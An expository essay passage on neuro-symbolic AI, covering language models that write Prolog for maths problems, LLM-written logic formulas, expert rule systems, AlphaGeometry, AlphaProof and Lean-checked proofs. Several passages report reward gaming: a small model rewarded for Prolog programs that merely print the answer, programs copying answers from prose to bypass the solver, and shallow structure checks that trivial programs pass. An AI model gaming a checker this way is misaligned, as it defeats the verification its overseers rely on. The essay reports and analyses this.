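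| Instructions | Scoring | Right answers | Programs with structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in numbered steps | basic | 89.87% | 1.60% |
| Reason in numbered steps | structure rewarded | 83.73% | 89.60% |
| State every number as a fact | basic | 66.93% | 94.67% |
| State every number as a fact | structure rewarded | 62.40% | 90.40% |
| Review the reasoning first | basic | 88.53% | 1.33% |
| Review the reasoning first | structure rewarded | 87.73% | 91.47% |

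The last row is hard to reconcile with a general trade-off between accuracy and structure. The self-reviewing model got 329 of 375 problems right, and over nine-tenths of its programs had structure. The most accurate version got eight more right, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy was much lower when the model had to state every number as a fact, but it was low under both scoring schemes, so those instructions are a likelier cause than the structure rewards.

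When the model had only one attempt, structure did lower accuracy. The self-reviewing version got 72.00% right, compared with 85.33% for numbered steps with basic scoring. The structured programs are longer and more likely to contain something that stops them from running. Retries mainly help when a program doesn't run, because they stop at the first program that returns a number, even if the number is wrong.

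The check for structure is also very shallow. A program passes if it has at least one predicate besides `solve` and at least one equation in braces. This one would pass, although it never uses its only fact:

```
cakes(60).
solve(C) :- { C = 10 }.
```

Another program in the paper has the right structure and gives the right answer, but it makes the basic mistake of capitalizing the name Walter. Prolog treats capitalized words as variables, so the fact that Walter works five days a week applies to everybody. This doesn't affect the answer because nobody else appears in the problem. If the problem compared Walter's wages with his sister's, the program could mix up the two.

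Reinforcement learning worked better than training the model to imitate sample programs, which reached at most 79.20% on the same 375 problems. But on GSM8K's official test, the best version of the trained model scored 80.21%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary seven-billion-weight model from the same family, scored 91.6%. For school mathematics, a somewhat larger model was a better choice than a small one with Prolog.

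Larger models also tend to solve the problem before they write the program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling, planning and logic problems. The models were instructed to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases they did at least some of it in prose. This took up 24% of all their reasoning. Most of the programs then computed the answer again, which made the earlier work redundant.

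About 9% of the programs that ran copied at least part of the answer from the prose, and 47 of them simply printed it. Copying the answer removes the protection that a solver is supposed to provide. When the answer in the prose was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was right, while about a third of the 84 programs that did their own search were.

The best remedy was to hide the numbers from the model. In Natalia's problem, the model would read that she sells N clips in April, and the program would receive the value of N only when it ran, so the model couldn't work out the answer in advance. This removed 97% of the premature solving without reducing accuracy, whereas warnings in the instructions removed only about a quarter.

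A program that works for any N can also be reused. *ReaComp* (2026) describes a system that turns language models' reasoning into solvers, then applies those solvers to new problems without using the models again. On hard tasks, the solvers matched or beat leading language models.

### Formulas for neuro-symbolic systems

A semantic probabilistic layer stops a network from giving forbidden answers. It needs a formula that permits exactly the right combinations of symbols, so one correct answer isn't enough to test the formula. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built auto-nesy-bench, a set of 18 tasks that includes driving, Sudoku, adding handwritten digits and finding routes on *Warcraft* maps. For each task, a language model receives an English description and a list of variables with their meanings, and writes a formula. If the formula has a syntax error, the model receives the error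 message and can correct the formula.

The score compares the combinations that the formula permits with those that an expert's formula permits. Take the rule that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. It permits seven of the eight combinations. Suppose the model misreads "if" as "if and only if". Its formula then permits only four combinations, all of them among the correct seven, and the F1 score is

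2 × 4 / (4 + 7) = 0.73

A layer with this formula could never output that a car is moving while the light is red, even if the camera image clearly shows it.

GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did best, with an average F1 of 0.786. About 8% of its formulas had syntax errors. The much smaller Qwen3-8b scored 0.372. On another collection, of puzzles generated from logical formulas, GPT-OSS-120b scored 0.963. It scored only 0.324 on 85 harder constraint problems, even though the researchers had removed those whose formulas were too large to compile.

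These scores are averages over several output formats and ways of asking. Across all the models, formulas written with the Python library CPMpy scored 0.575, while those in the plain numerical format that solvers read scored 0.364. Models again did better in a language they had probably seen often.

The researchers then built the formulas into semantic probabilistic layers, using the best format and instructions. GPT-OSS-120b's formulas permitted exactly the same combinations as the experts' on 16 of the 18 tasks. The resulting systems' F1 scores were, on average, less than 0.03 below those of systems with expert formulas. On one image-recognition task, the score was 0.35 with the expert formula and 0.27 with the model's, although the two formulas were equivalent, so differences of this size can arise without any mistake in the rule.

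One of the two inexact formulas permitted 1.75 times as many *Warcraft* routes as it should have, which lowered the score by only 0.03. The network had presumably learned from its training data that the extra routes were unlikely. A formula that is too strict can do more damage, because training can't restore an answer that the layer forbids. In a task about patterns of shapes, Qwen3-8b wrote a formula that permitted just 2% of the valid combinations, and the score dropped by 0.11. Qwen3-8b also failed to produce a usable formula for seven of the 18 tasks, and the comparison of predictions leaves out those seven.

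People had done much of the work beforehand. They chose the variables and explained what each one meant, as they did for the programs that learn rules from examples. They also wrote detailed descriptions, which produced an average F1 of 0.455, compared with 0.330 for less detailed ones. Someone who can describe a rule in that much detail has already acquired most of the knowledge needed to write it. Bortolotti and colleagues tested only open-weight models, however, so the strongest closed models may well write better formulas.

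### What has become cheaper

Turning knowledge into rules is the part of the work that has shrunk most. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining language models with rules, gives the example of a company policy that requires a receipt for claims above 500 francs. A language model drafts the rule in seconds, but checking it takes more effort.

Language models have made it easier to find out what specialists know, but only where somebody has already written it down. A model could turn the manual for DEC's new disk drive into draft rules in minutes instead of an afternoon. It has also absorbed much of the common sense that Cyc's staff typed in by hand. But DEC's experts left out special cases that they remembered only when they saw XCON make a mistake, and those cases weren't in any manual. A model could draft rules much faster than McDermott's group did, but the experts would still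 have to read and criticise the drafts.

It is harder to say how much less work it now takes to make rules work together, though models can handle very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days. By comparison, McDermott's group needed four person-months to rewrite XCON's 750 rules in OPS5.

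But an existing program completely specifies what a new version should do. For any input, an engineer can run both versions and check whether they do the same thing. An expert's knowledge doesn't provide such a test. The 50 orders that experts checked in 1979, for example, gave little warning of XCON's later problems. A language model could probably translate XCON into a new rule language quickly today, but a faithful translation would preserve XCON's mistakes.

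A company adding new rules has to rely on test cases. *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends adopting a draft rule only after it passes stored cases, and having the software list every past decision the rule would change. In the earlier power supply example, a stored export order would have revealed the missing cord, if someone had thought to store one. The guide adds that no check catches every error of meaning in a large set of rules.

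Maintaining the rules means doing all of this work again whenever something changes. At half a day per change, XCON's 12 daily changes would take about six people. If a model drafted each change and a person checked it in an hour, one or two people could do the job. The hour is a guess, and it would be too low for a rule that interacts with many others. Even so, the saving is large enough to make some rule-based systems affordable that weren't before.

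### Who checks the rules

The most realistic test comes from law. The Dutch government runs a website that uses decision tables, written by experts, to tell people whether they need a permit for activities that affect the environment. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had GPT-5.1 recreate 95 of these tables from the text of the law. On average, the new tables matched the official results in 51 to 53% of test scenarios. Graus had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the score.

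In one of the tables, the owner of a wind turbine has to notify the authorities if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two metres across, doesn't belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and isn't in the North Sea. Giving the model such a list of questions and the possible outcomes made its tables 37 to 54% more similar to the official ones. Labels for who does what in the legal text helped much less. The most useful information was a list experts had already drawn up, much like the variables in auto-nesy-bench. Graus concludes that models can reduce the manual work but that people still have to verify the result.

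Papers on American tax law differ on how much human help language models need. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o struggled to detect a contradiction in the tax code unless an expert guided it. But in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did best when it translated the statutes into Prolog itself, without being given translations that people had prepared.

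In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into rules, and ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions. Experts reviewed the rules and found that the model had translated most of the recommendations correctly. This is encouraging for a first draft, but a hospital would need to know which ones were mistranslated.

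*MedGuideX* (2026) uses a second language model for part of the checking. The first model turns each recommendation into a decision tree, and the second checks that every branch leads to a result and that the guideline supports every variable. Software then turns the tree into a program and tests whether the program runs and agrees with the tree. This is cheaper than a panel of doctors, but both models can misread a sentence in the same way.

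Reviews of business rules have been less demanding. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a language model wrote rules for telling apart similar product categories at Flipkart, an Indian online shop. The paper's three authors each judged 50 of the rules and accepted 87.3% on average. That may be good enough for sorting products, where a mistake does little harm, but the authors recommend approval by specialists when the stakes are high. If one in eight of the 3,100 changes made to XCON each year had been wrong, DEC's maintainers would have had to find nearly 400 bad changes a year.

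*interwhen* (2026) describes a way to reduce how much people have to read. A language model first writes a formal specification of a policy, then a program that applies the policy, together with a proof that the program meets the specification. A computer checks the proof, so people only have to compare the specification with the original text. They can't skip that comparison, because if the model wrote 5,000 francs instead of 500 in the specification, the proof would still be valid, and the program would accept claims for 4,000 francs without a receipt.

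## Neural networks that propose and symbolic programs that check

A computer can check a formal proof without information about how it was found. A neural network can therefore guess a proof while a small program, usually written by people, checks whether the guess is valid.

GPT-4's wrong answer to the four-digit number puzzle is a simple example. A program of about five lines could test all the conditions and reject 9731 without having any method for finding the number. The model could then propose other answers until it reached 9821.

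A neural network learns to make good guesses by training on many similar problems, and if the program catches a wrong guess, only time is lost. The program needs no training, because a few fixed rules are enough to check an answer exactly. Its results can also replace human labels in training. The network makes millions of attempts, and training makes the kinds that passed more likely. A loose check undermines this by rewarding bad attempts. For example, one small model was rewarded for writing Prolog programs that only printed the answer.

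### AlphaGeometry

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Its symbolic half is a deduction engine whose geometric rules are Horn clauses, like Prolog's. A typical rule is that two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel:

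```
parallel(A,B, E,F) :- perpendicular(A,B, C,D), perpendicular(C,D, E,F).
```

The engine works forward from the facts, as Datalog systems often do. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, but it has no rule that proves this directly.

1. The engine applies its rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It stops without reaching the goal.
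2. A language model reads the problem and proposes a new point, D, halfway between B and C.
3. The engine starts again with two more facts, that BD equals DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal, which completes the proof.
4. If the engine had failed again, the model would have proposed another point, for up to 16 rounds.

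The rules only relate points already in the diagram, so the engine always stops but can't add a new point such as D. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and the network has learned which ones tend to help. A useless point wastes time but can't make the proof wrong, because the engine does all the deduction.

The engine also does algebra with angles, ratios and distances. For example, if a, b and c are evenly spaced and d is halfway between a and c, d must equal b. The engine finds such equalities by solving all the equations together.

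The training used no human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. When a proof relied on a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million distinct theorems, about 9 million of which had at least one such point.

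The researchers tested several systems on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 onwards:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing proofs in prose | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| Engine with rules and algebra | 14 |
| Same engine, with new points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Same engine, with new points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

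Human gold medallists averaged 25.9 on these problems, according to the news site The Decoder. The engine alone solved 14, which was seven more than it solved without algebra and more than half of AlphaGeometry's total. The network added 11 to that, while the hand-written heuristics added four. On a larger set of 231 mostly easier problems, the heuristics reached 92.2% and AlphaGeometry 98.7%, so the network mattered most for hard problems. A later version, AlphaGeometry2, solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems, slightly more than an average gold medallist, according to The Decoder's *AlphaGeometry2*.

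### Lean and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry's formal language can express only about three-quarters of the olympiad's geometry problems, and nothing outside geometry. Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, covers mathematics in general. It is based on type theory. In most programming languages, a type is a kind of data, such as a number or a piece of text. In Lean a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", somebody writes a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order:

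```
fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that the function returns a value of the declared type. Every proof has to pass this check. People rarely write long proofs directly as functions. They use commands called tactics, such as one that splits a goal into two, and Lean builds the function from those.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, learned to choose the tactics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with three billion weights that reads the remaining goals, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs each tactic and returns the new goals, and a search program uses the estimates to decide which attempt to continue. The design follows AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with Lean replacing the rules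 of the game.

A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practice on. Many were mistranslations, which would ruin a program for calculating tax but did no harm here, because AlphaProof could learn from trying to prove or disprove any well-formed statement. Lean's checks were correct for the formal statement, whether or not it matched the original problem.

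At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. The two it did not solve were both in combinatorics. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, training on variants of the problem during that time.

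AlphaProof solved 33.2% of past olympiad problems with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days per problem, which is 360,000 times as much computation. Even with the extra computation, it solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% of those in number theory.

### Gold medals without a checker

At the 2025 olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both systems worked in ordinary language without Lean, and human graders marked their solutions. They did better than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 had done together, and they didn't need several days or a person to translate the problems.

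This is strong evidence against the claim that a network needs a symbolic partner to reason well about mathematics. GPT-4 working alone had solved none of AlphaGeometry's 30 problems, but that failure turned out to reflect the limits of GPT-4, not of neural networks in general. The result leaves open how anyone can tell that a proof is right when proofs are too numerous or too difficult for people to check.

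### The proofs of 2026

That situation arose in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. An unreleased model produced them, using on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model tried about 4,000 problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the ones standard methods give. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found that the proof centred on a bizarre new construction, and that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from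 AI. The network had come up with the construction and the argument. Lean checked a formal version, so mathematicians could know that the theorem was true before any of them understood why.

AlphaProof had used Lean at every step. OpenAI, by contrast, presented its Lean versions as formalizations of proofs it already had and promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them, so Lean served mainly to certify finished proofs.

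Estimates of the share of results with Lean code range from about a third to 45%. By early November, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is a small number, but a checker catches sign errors that a tired reader can miss.

Other proofs followed. In November an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared directly in Lean. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people rushed to check it with con-leche, a proof checker he had just created. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a quantum computing conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had formulated in 2009. Aaronson had mixed feelings about it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

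Translation into Lean, which had been the laborious part, also became much faster. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours, Quanta Magazine reports. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalizing a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours.

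### Few rules instead of thousands

Lean is based on type theory, a different foundation from Prolog's, so its success is not a comeback for Prolog. An ordinary Prolog system would also make a poor proof checker because it skips the occur check. AlphaGeometry's engine is closer to Prolog because it applies Horn clauses.

Prolog searched for answers and guaranteed that they followed from the program. It tried clauses in a fixed order, regardless of which looked promising. In AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, a neural network does much of the searching, while exact inference still guarantees that the answers follow logically. The results therefore support using logical inference in an AI system, but not Prolog's search method.

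They give even less support to expert systems. About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, and a new rule could stop an old one from ever applying. AlphaGeometry's engine descends from one with 75 rules of deduction, which don't need revising when a manufacturer launches a new product. Lean's kernel also applies a small set of general rules. People spent years writing Lean's enormous library of definitions and theorems by hand, but every theorem has to pass the kernel, and adding a new one can't make an old one false.

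### What a checker can miss

The kernel itself can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid and relied on a missing check in the kernel. It had also passed a second, independent checker, because that checker had an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. But an up-to-date version of the second checker would have caught this one, because its developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's.

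Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days, then went further with Con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds. Compiler errors are still possible, but it is now very unlikely that several current checkers would all accept an invalid proof.

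A correct proof of the wrong statement is a more stubborn problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could therefore prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. A 2004 olympiad problem requires a proof that a certain point lies between B and C. AlphaGeometry received a version that required only a proof that the point was on the line through B and C, and it proved that.

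For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. An expert can often read the Lean statement quickly, but sometimes reading it is a large job. The startup Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

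Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is still proved. But readers who want to learn from the written proof can't rely on the Lean check to show that it is correct. Blanchet (2026), in *PaperFormalizer*, describes software that stops and asks a paper's author whenever a statement has more than one reading, because only the author knows which one they meant.

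### Tasks with a partial checker or none

Mathematics is unusually well suited to checking. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training on a checker's verdicts would produce such a gap, because a network can attempt millions of proofs overnight and have each one checked, but no comparable checker exists for business plans or history essays. The gap also exists within mathematics. Lean can confirm a theorem but can't check whether it is interesting or whether the paper is readable, and Hubert and colleagues list mathematical taste among the open questions.

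Some companies now use their written rules to check language models. Amazon has sold a product for this, Automated Reasoning checks, since 2025. A customer uploads a policy, and a language model turns it into logical rules that the customer can review. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into the variables used in the rules, and a solver tests it against the rules. If the policy requires a receipt for claims above 500 francs, an answer that allows a 700-franc claim without one fails.

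Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%, but there seems to be no independent test of that figure. The solver is exact, so the weak points are the two translations. Even at 99% accuracy, checking 10,000 chatbot answers a day would produce about 100 wrong verdicts.

### What counts as neuro-symbolic

Marcus sees language models that write and run code as a vindication of neuro-symbolic AI. Others think the term should mean more than a neural network that can call an external tool. In *Unifying Ontology Construction and Semantic Alignment for Deterministic Enterprise Reasoning at Scale*, Zhu (2026) argues that even AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof lack "true fusion" because their networks don't build the logical structures they reason with. Zhu works for a software company and is presenting a rival design.

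The best-known classification, by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, doesn't settle the matter. In Scaraggi and colleagues' summary, it has six types: the first is ordinary neural networks, the second includes AlphaGo, and the sixth is a full integration that no system had achieved. Yet some people put a chatbot that queries a mathematics program in the sixth type, arguing that the network calls the symbolic reasoner.

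If a system is neuro-symbolic whenever a neural network and explicit rules both contribute to its answer, a chatbot that uses Python to multiply qualifies. Most commercial chatbots also qualify, so the label barely helps distinguish between systems. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a borderline case, because Lean may have added a lot to the reasons for believing the proof without helping to find it.

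Removing one part of a system and measuring the difference is more informative than knowing that the system combines a language model with a symbolic program. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 problems on its own. Adding GPT-4 to the engine solved one more, and adding AlphaGeometry's own language model, which was trained for the job, solved 11 more.
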